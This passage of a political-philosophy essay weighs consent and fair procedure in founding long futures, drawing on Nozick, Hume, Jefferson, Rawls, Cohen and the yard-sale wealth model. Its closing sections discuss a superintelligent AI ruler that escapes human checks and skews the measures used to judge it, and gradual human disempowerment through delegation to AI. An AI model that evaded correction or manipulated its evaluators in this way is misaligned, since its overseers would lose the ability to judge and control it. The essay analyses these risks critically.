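Making the exception depend on the kind of gain seems more promising. Making a splendid future a trillionth better would not avert the "catastrophic moral horror" that Nozick had in mind as a possible exception, but preventing extinction might. A defender of this version would still have to say whether reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is enough, because people who want to seize control can nearly always claim that much.

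A constraint outside the ranking avoids weighing the wrong against the size of the future. Someone who accepts it can admit that the seizure would lead to a better future and still hold that nobody may carry it out. Its main difficulty is justifying refusal when the stakes are this high. An absolute constraint would forbid forging one signature even if that were the only way to save 10³⁵ lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick never explains why rights should always take priority, except perhaps over preventing a catastrophe. An exception for catastrophe brings back the problem of the threshold.

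The constraint also has to protect more than people's welfare. In a chapter on risk and compensation, Nozick allows some acts that cross people's boundaries without their consent, if the victims are compensated enough to be no worse off. According to the encyclopedia, this fits badly with his talk of inviolable persons, and he later returns to a stronger view of rights as control over what happens to oneself and one's property. A group that seized control of a vastly rich future could easily compensate every surviving person it had wronged, and only the stronger view would give those people a complaint that compensation could not remove.

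Even then, a constraint guides only people who are deciding what to do. Mara can use it to work out whether she may seize power, but her descendants can't use it to judge whether their world is worse because she did.

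## Consent to a future

On the strictest version of the constraint, nobody may take power over people who haven't agreed to it, however good the result. Much then depends on what counts as agreeing to a future. Even in the agreed future, where every adult on the islands accepts the constitution, the children alive at the time do not accept it, and neither does anyone born later.

To say that a future came about by consent, we have to specify who consented, to what, when, and what else they could have chosen. A woman may authorise delegates to draft a constitution without accepting the one they bring back. She may accept it at twenty and reject it at fifty. If the delegates control the only grain store and feed only those who sign, her signature is better evidence that she needed food than that she accepted the constitution.

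### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

Actual consent is something a person does at a particular time. It is express if she says or signs that she agrees, and tacit if she shows it another way, such as by accepting the benefits of an arrangement. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to in circumstances, often idealised ones, that may never arise. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, warns against confusing it with actual consent about a hypothetical event. A person who promises to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still at the garage on Friday has already consented, even if the car is ready on Thursday.

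Actual consent is a past event, so a principle that requires it is historical in Nozick's sense, but such consent hardly ever happens. David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought that almost every government on record had begun in conquest or usurpation. He wrote that even in the English Revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people changed the succession for nearly ten million. He also wrote that in Athens, counting women, slaves and foreigners, less than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws ever voted on them.

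A common remedy is to say that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. Hume compared this to saying that a man freely accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day is in a similar position. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who knows a country's laws and chooses to settle there. So staying is evidence of consent only if people know they have a choice and are able to leave. In a future where one government rules every inhabited place, staying is not evidence of consent because people have nowhere else to go.

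### The thief and the contractualist reply

The seizers might appeal to hypothetical consent instead. They can argue that the islanders would have accepted the constitution, since every adult accepts the same one in the agreed future.

The thief in *Distributive Justice* has a weaker excuse, since he can say only that his victims could have given him the goods. But an excuse that they would have done so is little better. Suppose a woman has decided to give her bicycle to her neighbour on Saturday, and he steals it on Friday. He may end up with exactly what she would have given him, but the bicycle was still hers when he took it.

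Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but discovered on Tuesday that it was valuable, a court can't justly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. In another example, poker players find in the middle of a hand that a card is missing, and one tells another, "You would have agreed beforehand to abandon such hands." Dworkin says the real argument is that abandoning the hand is fair, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing to it.

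He allows that hypothetical consent can matter. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later converts to another religion and condemns the doctor for it. But the doctor relies on what the man wants at the time and can't ask him, whereas the seizers could have asked the islanders. And before three years of bargaining, the islanders may have had no settled wish for this constitution to rely on.

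Contractualists, who justify principles by asking what people would agree to under suitable conditions, can accept all this. They don't have to claim that imaginary agreements bind real people or transfer their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes agreement in recent theories as a "test" of what reasons we have. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Rawls says that an agreement nobody made should interest us because its conditions are ones we already accept, or could come to accept on reflection. The veil of ignorance, for example, reflects the belief that nobody should get better terms merely for being born rich.

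Stark adds that the objection has force only where we would expect an obligation to require actual consent. Injuring people is wrong whether or not one has agreed not to, so a philosopher can use a hypothetical agreement to explain why it is wrong without treating that agreement as a substitute for a real promise. Political principles are harder to defend this way because a state enforces them. For these principles, Stark's defence depends on a particular view of how a state's legitimacy relates to its citizens' duty to obey.

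This is a good reply, but it does not help the seizers. If we apply the test of hypothetical agreement to the constitution, both futures pass because their texts are identical, so the test is working as an end-state standard. To judge the founding, we have to ask what rule about founding governments people would accept. They would probably reject a rule that let any group take power provided it then governed well, because nobody could check in advance that it would. They would want founders to ask first, so hypothetical agreement can support a historical principle, but here that principle requires founders to get actual consent.

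### Risks that nobody asked people to accept

A group can also impose a future on people by risking their lives. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If creating superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, she shares that risk, so they conclude that fairness requires her to receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, especially when nobody could compensate them for the harm, for example because they would be dead.

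*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. If the girl faces that risk and would otherwise live another 60 good years, her expected loss is 6 good years. She can be compensated only if she survives, which has a 90 per cent chance, so to make up for the risk, her benefits in that case must be worth at least 6 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.7 good years.

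With that much compensation, the gamble is no worse for her on average than safety, but she still hasn't agreed to it. Dworkin distinguishes what is in someone's interest given the odds beforehand from what turns out to be in their interest. A bet can be a good one for me to make and still lose, and a stranger isn't entitled to place it with my money just because it's a good bet.

However, we can't require consent for every risk, since anyone who drives a car slightly endangers people who never agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that even requiring compensation could discourage useful experiments if innovators had to pay for the risks they create but weren't paid for the benefits to others. Compensation seems enough when risks are small and people impose similar ones on each other, but the girl's risk is neither small nor mutual. If the gamble succeeds and makes her rich, an end-state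 theorist who considers only how her life went has nothing to object to. On a historical view, it still matters that the gamble was imposed on her and on billions of others.

### Agreements that outlive the people who made them

Hume noted that an original contract could bind people today only if fathers could consent for their most remote descendants. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson tried to calculate how long an agreement can last. He began from the claim that the earth belongs to the living. If a man could burden his land with debts that outlasted him, the land would belong to the dead, and Jefferson thought the same was true of a whole generation.

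Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At the start they may bind themselves for 34 years, and in their last year for only one. Real generations overlap, so he used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon to calculate how long it takes for half the adults alive at any moment to die. He got 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after that time, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

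Under this rule, the constitution of the agreed future expired 281 years before the time of the islanders we have been considering, unless people renewed it every 19 years. Without renewal, the founding agreement gave that constitution better standing than the seizers' constitution for only the first 19 years.

Even within those years, a law binds many people who never agreed to it, because Jefferson based the term on when the original voters cease to be a majority. His imaginary society has 348,417 adults, and 10,675 people turn 21 each year, so ten years after a vote more than a quarter of the adults had been too young to take part.

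Madison replied in February 1790 that the living own the earth only in its natural state. He argued that they owe something in return if they benefit from improvements the dead made, and that a nation may borrow to repel an invasion whose evils would have lasted for generations. He asked only that the burdens people inherit not exceed the benefits. This is a good argument for inheriting some debts, but it rests on benefit rather than consent. If sea walls still keep the islands' fields dry, later islanders may owe the cost of maintaining them, and it makes no difference whether the founders or the seizers built them.

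Even if everyone alive today consented to a long future at its founding, almost none of the people who lived in it would have consented. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite a conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, or about 10,000 for each person now alive. If the future holds the 10³⁵ lives mentioned earlier, the ratio is about 10²⁵ to one.

A defender can answer that founders need the agreement of the people they act on, and that a seizure wrongs those people no matter how many others come later. This explains why the seizers acted wrongly, but not why a founding agreement should make institutions any more legitimate for someone born ten thousand years later.

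### People who would not otherwise exist

Large decisions also change who will be born. Suppose one constitution leads to Alma's birth and another to Bruno's, and each would have a good life. Neither can consent in advance. Whichever of them is born may well be glad of the choice, since they owe their existence to it. But a much worse constitution could get the same approval, provided the people born under it still had lives worth living. So later approval from people who wouldn't otherwise exist is weak evidence that a choice was legitimate.

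Barrett and Schmidt note that this problem may also limit the democratic principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If Alma would never have existed under the other constitution, it is unclear in what sense the decision affects her interests. But she may object to how others rule her without claiming that she would have been better off under a different system. A person born into slavery can condemn it even if their parents would never have met without it.

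Whether present governments rule over future people is disputed. Barrett and Schmidt report that Ludvig Beckman thinks they can't, because future people can repeal or change today's laws. Tyler John argues that whatever makes a government answerable to its living subjects, such as coercion or domination, also holds between generations. Beckman's argument works only for decisions that later people can undo. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that some technical systems governments come to depend on are hard to reverse, so later publics can't trace the resulting authority to any choice of their own. In such cases, John's argument seems stronger to me.

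### People who refuse

Even among the living, some will refuse consent. Suppose 3 per cent of the islanders reject the constitution and the rest put it into force anyway. Madison argued that a majority's right to bind a minority comes from an agreement made for convenience, not from the law of nature, and that in strict theory everyone must first accept majority rule. Since people born later have not expressly accepted it, he proposed inferring their tacit assent where they show no positive dissent. That inference does not cover the 3 per cent, because they dissent openly.

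If we require unanimity instead, each person has a veto, and among eight billion people somebody will refuse almost anything. A veto also decides the future for everyone else. If people who want a powerful new technology share a planet with people who want to prevent it, one group will live in a future it rejected. People who demand universal consent to change often assume that leaving things as they are needs no consent. They need to defend that assumption, because most people never agreed to the present arrangements either.

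Campaigners usually ask for less than everyone's consent. *An International Agreement* describes a statement of late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and "strong public buy-in". Wide support would be good evidence that a plan was acceptable, but people who still objected would face the same risk as everyone else. Dissenters can sometimes live separately, as the 3 per cent could if they kept one island under its old customs, but living separately would not protect them from human extinction.

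### Renewable consent

If a founding agreement covers too few people, we could instead require that each generation be able to leave or revise what it inherits. Gregory and Maheshwari defend a similar idea in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that permanent institutions for protecting the far future are incompatible with democracy. They think democratic authority depends on the ongoing consent of living people. In their view, officials must regularly seek re-election and answer to people who live alongside them, later voters must be able to reverse earlier decisions, and society's direction must stay open.

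One example is a safety rule that only a 90 per cent majority can change. If people adopted it in 2025, 11 per cent of voters in 2075 could keep it in force against the wishes of everyone else.

A formal right to change the law may not be enough. Jefferson argued that being able to repeal a law does not leave people as free as if it had expired. The power of repeal "is not an equivalent", he wrote, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. An evenly split legislature cannot repeal a law, so the law stays in force unless it was set to expire. Madison, however, warned that if all laws lapsed together, most property rights would lapse with them, and people would fight over what should replace them.

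Renewable consent shifts attention from the founding to every later period, and much of what it requires can be checked without knowing any history.

| Requirement | Can we check it without knowing the past? |
|---|---|
| People have somewhere else to go and can afford to get there | Yes |
| A majority can change the institutions in practice | Yes |
| People know what the alternatives are | Yes |
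| Each generation has considered its institutions and kept or changed them | No |
| Nobody altered people's wishes in order to get their agreement | No |

A historical requirement has thus become partly structural, because exit, revision and knowledge are features of how people live at a given time. An end-state theorist can therefore include them in a description of the final condition. A happy world whose kindly government nobody could ever remove fails these requirements whether it began with a unanimous vote or a conquest. The two island futures do equally well on them, because we stipulated that people can change the constitution in the same ways in both. If later generations also use that power in the same ways, renewable consent gives us no reason to prefer either future after the founders' time.

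The power to revise also needs some protection from revision. If the fifth generation makes its constitution permanent, the sixth loses a power the fifth had. To prevent this, the founders would have to entrench a rule that no generation may take the power to revise away from its successors. Such a rule is hard to reconcile with Gregory and Maheshwari's claim that nothing in a democracy is permanent. But the rule is easier to justify than most permanent rules, because it leaves every generation with the same power.

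Keeping everything else open can be dangerous. Suppose each generation has a one in a thousand chance of repealing a vital safeguard and destroying itself as a result. The chance of surviving a thousand generations is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that safety might justify giving up some democracy, but they want those who support doing so to acknowledge the loss. Barrett and Schmidt emphasise the opposite risk, that people who are uncertain which values are correct will entrench the wrong ones for a very long time. Whether a permanent rule is acceptable depends on what it protects. A ban on a weapon that could kill everyone preserves later generations' ability to choose by protecting their existence, whereas a permanent official religion only restricts that ability. Someone who values renewable consent can therefore accept a few entrenched safeguards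 like the weapons ban, although founders will be tempted to describe all their preferred policies as safeguards of this kind.

### Rulers whom people cannot judge

Renewal also means little if people can't assess what they are renewing. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers an AI system far more capable than any human institution. People give it authority over a limited area, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override or dissolve the system and must periodically reauthorise it. Formally, this looks like renewable consent.

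Rost assesses the arrangement on six conditions:

- legitimacy, or whether it has a defensible right to govern;
- accountability, or whether it must explain itself and face sanctions;
- corrigibility, or whether people can correct it or shut it down;
- non-domination, or whether people can effectively contest its power;
- subsidiarity, or whether it handles only what lower levels of government cannot;
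- institutional resilience, or whether society can cope if it fails.

Consent isn't on the list, although periodic reauthorisation is part of the case. Rost finds structural failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. Better design might repair subsidiarity and resilience, for example by having several systems check one another, but Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination require new political theory. The failures of accountability and corrigibility depend more on the current limits of technology.

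The underlying difficulty is the loss of what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Few voters understand monetary policy in detail, but legislators, with help from economists, can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target, question its officials and replace its leaders. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. With a vastly more capable ruler, Rost argues, the checks fail together, because all of them depend on people's ability to judge its performance independently. The ruler could also influence the measures people use to judge it. Authorisation then "becomes nominal", because people still vote but can't tell whether they have good reason to vote no.

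One might object that standards drawn from democratic theory were bound to condemn such a ruler. Rost answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions; central banks, for example, largely meet the standard of accountability. That shows the standards can distinguish between institutions, but not that they are the right ones for this case. The argument also assumes a single system whose reasoning people couldn't follow even with full access to it. If the reasoning were merely hidden, better tools for inspecting it might solve much of the problem.

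Consent does not always require understanding. A patient can validly consent to an operation whose details she could never follow, because she can get a second opinion, look at the surgeon's results and refuse. People under a superintelligent ruler would need similar safeguards. Rost suggests limiting its authority to areas where they can judge the results.

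## Whether fair steps always lead to an acceptable result

People might gradually give a superintelligent ruler its authority through thousands of decisions, each voluntary and sensible. Someone who judged futures purely by their history would have to accept the result, whatever it was. Nozick held a view of this kind about property, writing in *Distributive Justice* that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just."

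Nozick compared just exchanges to logical inference, in which three million valid steps preserve truth as well as three do. Likewise, if a distribution is just and the first exchange preserves its justice, the second exchange also begins from a just distribution, and so on for as long as people keep trading. This is an ambitious claim about long-term futures, because it means that no number of just steps can turn a just society into an unjust one.

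But logicians have an account of truth that doesn't depend on their rules of inference, so they can check whether a rule ever leads from truths to a falsehood. Nozick has no separate account of a just distribution to check his rules of transfer against. He therefore has to defend each kind of transfer directly, and he left most of that work undone.

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged Nozick's claim that just steps preserve justice with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A rolling pin rolls out of one person's kitchen and downhill into another's. The second person honestly mistakes it for one he lost long ago, and keeps it. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the pin still isn't his. The encyclopedia answers that Nozick didn't count a step as just simply because nobody does wrong in it. The step must also be of a kind that transfers ownership. This answers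 the example but makes the claim much less informative. If a just step is defined as one that passes on a just title, then just steps preserve justice by definition, and the whole dispute is about which steps qualify.

Even if Nozick's claim is true, people living thousands of years in the future could rarely use it to show that their own holdings are just, because those holdings would have passed through so many transfers. If each transfer of a plot of land had an independent 99 per cent chance of being just, the chance that the last 100 were all just would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

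### How fair steps can make everyone worse off

Even if Nozick is right about justice, a series of just steps can make a future worse, and not only through bad luck such as a crop disease.

Suppose 100 islanders trade at a weekly market. Two of them start trading with each other at home to avoid the market fee, which makes each of them 1 unit better off. Without them the market is slightly smaller and duller, which makes each of the other 98 people 0.05 units worse off. Nobody has a right to have others trade at the market, so nobody has suffered an injustice. But if all 100 people pair off like this, each gains 1 unit from their own arrangement and loses 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 units from the other 49 arrangements, so everyone ends up 1.45 units worse off.

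Each pair acted sensibly, since leaving the market made them better off whatever the others did. Nobody stole, lied or used force. If the original situation was just, Nozick's claim implies that the final one is too. But every islander would prefer to go back.

### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished three ways in which a fair procedure can be related to a just result.

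In perfect procedural justice, we know what the right result is and have a procedure that is sure to produce it. If two people should get equal shares of a cake, one can cut it and let the other choose. The cutter expects to get the smaller piece, so he cuts as evenly as he can.

In imperfect procedural justice, we know what the right result would be but have no procedure that guarantees it. A criminal court should convict a defendant only if he is guilty, but it can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man.

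In pure procedural justice, a result is fair because people actually followed a fair procedure, and there is no separate standard for the right result. In Rawls's example, if people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever each person has at the end is fair.

A purely historical view of the future requires pure procedural justice, meaning that there is no standard of a good future beyond whether people reached it by fair procedures. An end-state theorist can value votes, contracts and constitutions as fairly reliable ways of reaching a good future, much as we value trials as fairly reliable ways of finding out who is guilty. The purely historical view implies that a thriving civilization and an extinct one would be equally good if people had reached both by faultless steps, which is very hard to believe. A gambler who loses a fair bet can't complain that the result is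 unfair, but he is still poorer, and his children may go hungry.

On a more plausible view, a fair procedure decides only among acceptable results. Rawls thought that principles of justice often permit a range of laws, and that any law within the range is just if a properly constituted legislature passes it. He called this quasi-pure procedural justice. Applied to futures, it would mean that people may settle on any of a great many good futures if they do so fairly, but a fair procedure can't make a terrible future acceptable. An end-state standard would set the limits of the range, so this view is only partly historical.

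### Wilt Chamberlain

Nozick's best-known argument for his claim begins by letting his opponent choose the starting distribution, which he calls D1. Perhaps everyone has an equal share. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket to a home game. The fans drop the coins into a special box with his name on it. A million people come to see him during the season, so he receives

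1,000,000 × $0.25 = $250,000,

which is more than anyone else has. Nozick calls the new distribution D2.

He concludes that D2 is just. The fans were entitled to their money under D1, and they chose to spend it on basketball instead of candy bars or movies. People who stayed at home had no claim to the fans' money before the games and still have their own shares afterwards. He also concludes that nobody can keep a society in a favoured pattern without continually interfering in people's lives, because people will keep upsetting the pattern by buying, selling and giving things away.

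These conclusions don't depend on each other. An egalitarian could agree that preserving equality requires constant interference and still think D2 is unjust. Someone else could think D2 is perfectly just, since the pattern they favour is loose enough to permit it.

In arguing that D2 is just, Nozick assumes that people own their shares under D1 with no conditions attached. He asks what the shares were for, if not to do something with. But the egalitarian might have given them out on the condition that people pay tax on very large incomes. The fans could then still pay Chamberlain, who would owe tax on most of what he received. To rule this out, Nozick has to assume unconditional ownership, which is the view of property he was trying to support. The example does make that view attractive, since it seems meddlesome to object to a million happy people spending 25 cents each.

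### The people who didn't buy tickets

Cohen (2009), in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, first published in 1977, denied that the fans' spending leaves everyone else unaffected. The use a person can make of a share depends partly on what others have. Suppose eleven islanders have 100 coins each and often bid against one another for land by the sea. One of them gives a concert, and nine of the others pay her 5 coins each. She now has 145 coins and the nine have 95 each. The man who stayed at home still has 100, but she can now outbid him for any plot. Cohen was especially concerned that great wealth gives its owner power over other people.

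Nozick could answer that the man was never entitled to win an auction, so he has lost nothing that belonged to him. That is correct on the entitlement theory, but when we ask how good a future is, and not only whether its holdings are just, the man's loss counts even if he had no right to avoid it. *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) similarly objects that a voluntary trade may leave other people worse off, "a point Nozick does not address". Nozick did discuss third parties, however. He argued that their legitimate shares stay the same, and in a footnote he considered whether a transfer might change their options.

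How much harm outsiders suffer is partly a question of fact. *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* (Rodgers and Rodgers, 2017) defends the example against Gordon Barnes, who thinks it fails because Nozick neglected practical, empirical questions. We can't learn from a thought experiment how much power $250,000 gives one man, and in a country of many millions it may be very little. So Cohen's case refutes only the suggestion that the payments concern nobody else. It doesn't establish that D2 in particular is unjust, although Jacobin's *How Capitalism Undermines Freedom* (2024) calls the case a refutation of Nozick.

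Cohen also pointed to people who are not yet born. The fans' children never decided whether to buy a ticket, but they will grow up in a society where Chamberlain's children have far more than they do. Nozick can reply that the children had no claim to their parents' 25 cents. But much of the example's appeal comes from the fans being glad to pay. Later generations haven't consented, and in a long future they include almost everybody.

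Even the fans made a narrower choice than the argument implies, because each of them chose only to exchange 25 cents for an afternoon of basketball. They did not choose a society in which one man has $250,000, and Cohen asked whether they would still have paid if they had thought about that result.

### How fair bargains can undermine later ones

Rawls replied to Nozick in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1977) that a bargain is fair only if people have real alternatives and nobody has overwhelming bargaining power. Many bargains can gradually destroy these conditions, even if each was fair when people made it.

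Suppose a family owns one ten-millionth as much as everyone else put together, and its wealth grows 1 per cent a year relative to theirs. After about 1,620 years, the family will own as much as everyone else combined, because 1.01¹⁶²⁰ is roughly ten million. The family could do this without cheating anyone, but a worker who negotiates with it then may have to accept terms his ancestors could have refused, because few other employers are left.

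The same contract can therefore be fair in one century and unfair in another. In a proof, by contrast, a rule that is valid at line three is still valid at line three thousand. Nozick could formally keep his claim by saying that the later contracts are unjust. But he would then need a test of whether a step is just that depends on how much everyone has at the time, which would make the test partly structural.

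Rawls didn't think people could prevent this erosion by behaving better, because nobody can foresee how their own bargains will combine with everyone else's, and rules that made individuals responsible for the combined result would be too complicated to follow. He proposed that people bargain freely under simple rules while institutions keep restoring fair background conditions, for example by taxing inheritance. He could still call the results a matter of pure procedural justice, provided the procedure includes those institutions.

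### Keeping a society in its final condition

Nozick's conclusion about interference creates a problem for anyone who hopes to keep society in an ideal condition for thousands of years. Suppose planners want the islanders to have equal shares for that long. If people may give presents or pay to hear a singer, their shares will soon become unequal. An authority would have to prevent such transfers or keep reversing them. The ideal condition would then have to include that authority, its knowledge of everyone's dealings, and the danger that somebody would misuse its powers.

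Nozick thought everyone would preserve the pattern voluntarily only under three unrealistic conditions. They would all have to want the pattern more than anything else, know which of their own actions would upset it, and coordinate those actions with people far away. Cohen answered the coordination problem by suggesting that people who value equality but see no point in boycotting a game alone could vote for a tax that keeps differences in wealth within limits, then spend their money as they like. That works while most people continue to want equality. Over ten thousand years, about 400 generations would have to want it, and planners who tried to guarantee this would have to control what people value as well as what they own.

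Nozick's own minimal state needs constant interference too. For as long as people own things, its police have to stop thieves and its courts have to settle disputes about ownership. He would say that thieves have no right to steal, whereas fans have a right to pay Chamberlain. So his objection is to interfering with people's rights, and we can't judge how serious that objection is just by how often the authorities step in.

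Looser patterns also need much less interference. Under strict equality, each of the million payments upsets the pattern. Suppose instead that the average income is $10,000 and nobody may end the year with more than ten times that. The fans can all pay to watch Chamberlain, and the authorities have to intervene only once a year, when they tax away the $150,000 he has above the limit.

Nozick also considered this kind of periodic correction. If people may keep what others give them only for a limited time, he asked, why not confiscate it immediately? One answer is that Chamberlain keeps $100,000 and can use the rest for several months. Someone who thinks the tax violates Chamberlain's rights will object however rarely the authorities collect it. But for a society that has to last ten thousand years, a tax office that examines the largest incomes is very different from an authority that has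 to monitor every gift.

### The yard-sale model

Rawls's gamblers make a series of fair bets, and mathematicians have worked out what can happen if such a series never ends. In the yard-sale model, two people chosen at random trade, and some wealth passes between them because one pays slightly too much or too little. The amount is a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth, and a fair coin decides who gains it.

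The writer Brian Hayes named the yard-sale model. According to *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014), he was improving on an earlier model in which the loser of a trade gave up a fraction of their own wealth. He called the earlier one the theft-and-fraud model, because nobody in it would willingly trade with a poorer person. In the yard-sale model both sides risk the same amount, so rich and poor have no strategic reason to avoid each other.

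Let x be the poorer person's wealth and y the richer person's, and suppose the stake is 20 per cent of x. The update rule is:

- If the poorer person wins, x becomes x + 0.2x and y becomes y − 0.2x.
- If the poorer person loses, x becomes x − 0.2x and y becomes y + 0.2x.

Someone who starts with 100 and wins has 120. If she then loses, she gives up 24 and has 96. If she loses first, she has 80, and then winning 16 also brings her to 96. One win and one loss therefore cost her 4 per cent, provided she is the poorer party both times. Ten wins and ten losses leave her with about 66, and fifty of each with about 13.

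The bets are nevertheless fair, because her four equally likely results after two rounds are 144, 96, 96 and 64, which average 100. But she is worse off in three of the four. A richer partner with 1,000 risks the same 20 coins in the first round, only 2 per cent of his wealth. As *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains, the richer person can survive longer runs of bad luck, while the poorer person's stakes shrink as she loses, which makes it harder to recover.

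*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that, with probability 1, one person's share of the total wealth approaches 100 per cent as the trades continue, and everyone else's approaches zero. Each person's chance of ending up with everything equals the share they started with. If 100 people begin with equal shares, each has a 1 per cent chance. These chances stay the same even if some people always stake smaller fractions than others.

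The proof measures how concentrated wealth is by squaring each person's share and adding up the squares. The sum is 1 if one person has everything and smaller otherwise. When two people stake an amount s, the sum rises by 2s² on average. For example, if two people each have half the wealth and stake 0.1, one ends up with 0.6 and the other with 0.4, so the sum rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Because the sum can never exceed 1, the stakes must eventually shrink towards zero. But people keep meeting at random, and any two who both had substantial wealth would eventually stake a substantial amount. The stakes can therefore shrink towards zero only if one person comes to own nearly everything.

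Börgers and Greengard prove that one person also ends up with everything if the coin favours the richer person. This can happen even if the coin favours the poorer one. The conditions in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) imply that, when the stake is 20 per cent, the poorer person has to win more than about 55 per cent of the time to prevent it. At 54 per cent, the poorer person gains an average of 1.6 per cent of their wealth in every trade, but one person still ends up with everything.

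Suppose 100 people start with 1 unit of wealth each and gamble until one person has all 100 units. Nozick included gambling winnings among the things people may justly hold, so he would have to call this result just if the bets were voluntary and honest. But it could still be terrible. If each person's welfare is the square root of their wealth, total welfare falls from 100 to 10.

The model leaves out wages, saving, production and the fact that real trades usually benefit both sides, so it is poor evidence about how actual economies develop. But it refutes the common assumption that if every step is fair and favours nobody, the result will be reasonably balanced.

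Suppose the authorities interfere after each round by taxing everyone the same fraction of their wealth and dividing the proceeds equally. Börgers and Greengard point out that any such tax, however small, stops one person from getting everything. With 100 people and a 1 per cent tax, nobody can fall below 0.01 per cent of the total, but that is only a hundredth of an equal share. They also report an earlier result for very large populations in which the coin favours the rich: if the tax is below a certain rate, a vanishingly small part of the population still ends up with a substantial share of all wealth. So Nozick was right that the interference can never stop, but it can be light if people mind only the most extreme inequality and trade doesn't strongly favour the rich.

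### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make an argument of the same form about AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do things, even if machines never suddenly seize control, as they do in many accounts of an AI catastrophe. In a passage quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), they describe people who are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

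Their argument begins with the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI can do the work better, that reason weakens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this could happen in three areas. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their say in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, officials come to depend on AI to run a state that is effective but no longer democratic.

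No one has to act unjustly for this to happen. A company may let AI set its prices because the AI does it better than the staff did, and a minister may let AI draft a bill because the deadline is tomorrow. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people voluntarily granting AI more and more power in a vicious cycle. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it, without malice.

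Competition could produce the result even if few people changed their minds. Suppose companies that keep people in charge grow by 3 per cent a year, while companies that leave every decision to AI grow by 10 per cent. If the second group starts with 1 per cent of the economy, it will have more than half after about 70 years, even if no company in the first group has shrunk, closed or changed its policy.

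*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies patterns of disempowerment among individuals in real use of language models. It counts deferring to AI as a loss of power only when this leads to something like a distorted view of reality or value judgements that aren't authentically the user's own. If people disempowered in this way outcompete people who work without AI, important work could drift away from human values. But the study treats the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the patterns it examines, so evidence that some users are disempowered is only weak evidence that humanity will be.

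Kulveit and colleagues object to where the delegations lead, and they don't need to claim that anyone used force or fraud. This is an end-state objection because it concerns how much influence people end up with. Someone who judged futures only by the fairness of each step could agree with every prediction in the paper and see nothing wrong.

### Replies to the argument about AI

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI, whose aims differ from those of the people it is meant to serve, or end with some people holding all the power. Even if human labour becomes worthless, people will still own capital. All income will go to those owners, who can have AI invest it for them, unless AI earns wages, which governments can tax. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask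 truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, then cooperate to prevent it. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is not very reassuring. A future in which a few owners have nearly everything resembles the outcome of the yard-sale model, and people could reach it by equally fair steps.

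The reply also depends on owners keeping control of what they own. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how much it collects or how the government spends it. People who own AI-run companies could end up in a similar position. English kings lost their powers in conflicts with Parliament, though, rather than by delegating them bit by bit for convenience. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II. If that history is a guide, people with real power tend to notice when they are losing it and fight to keep it.

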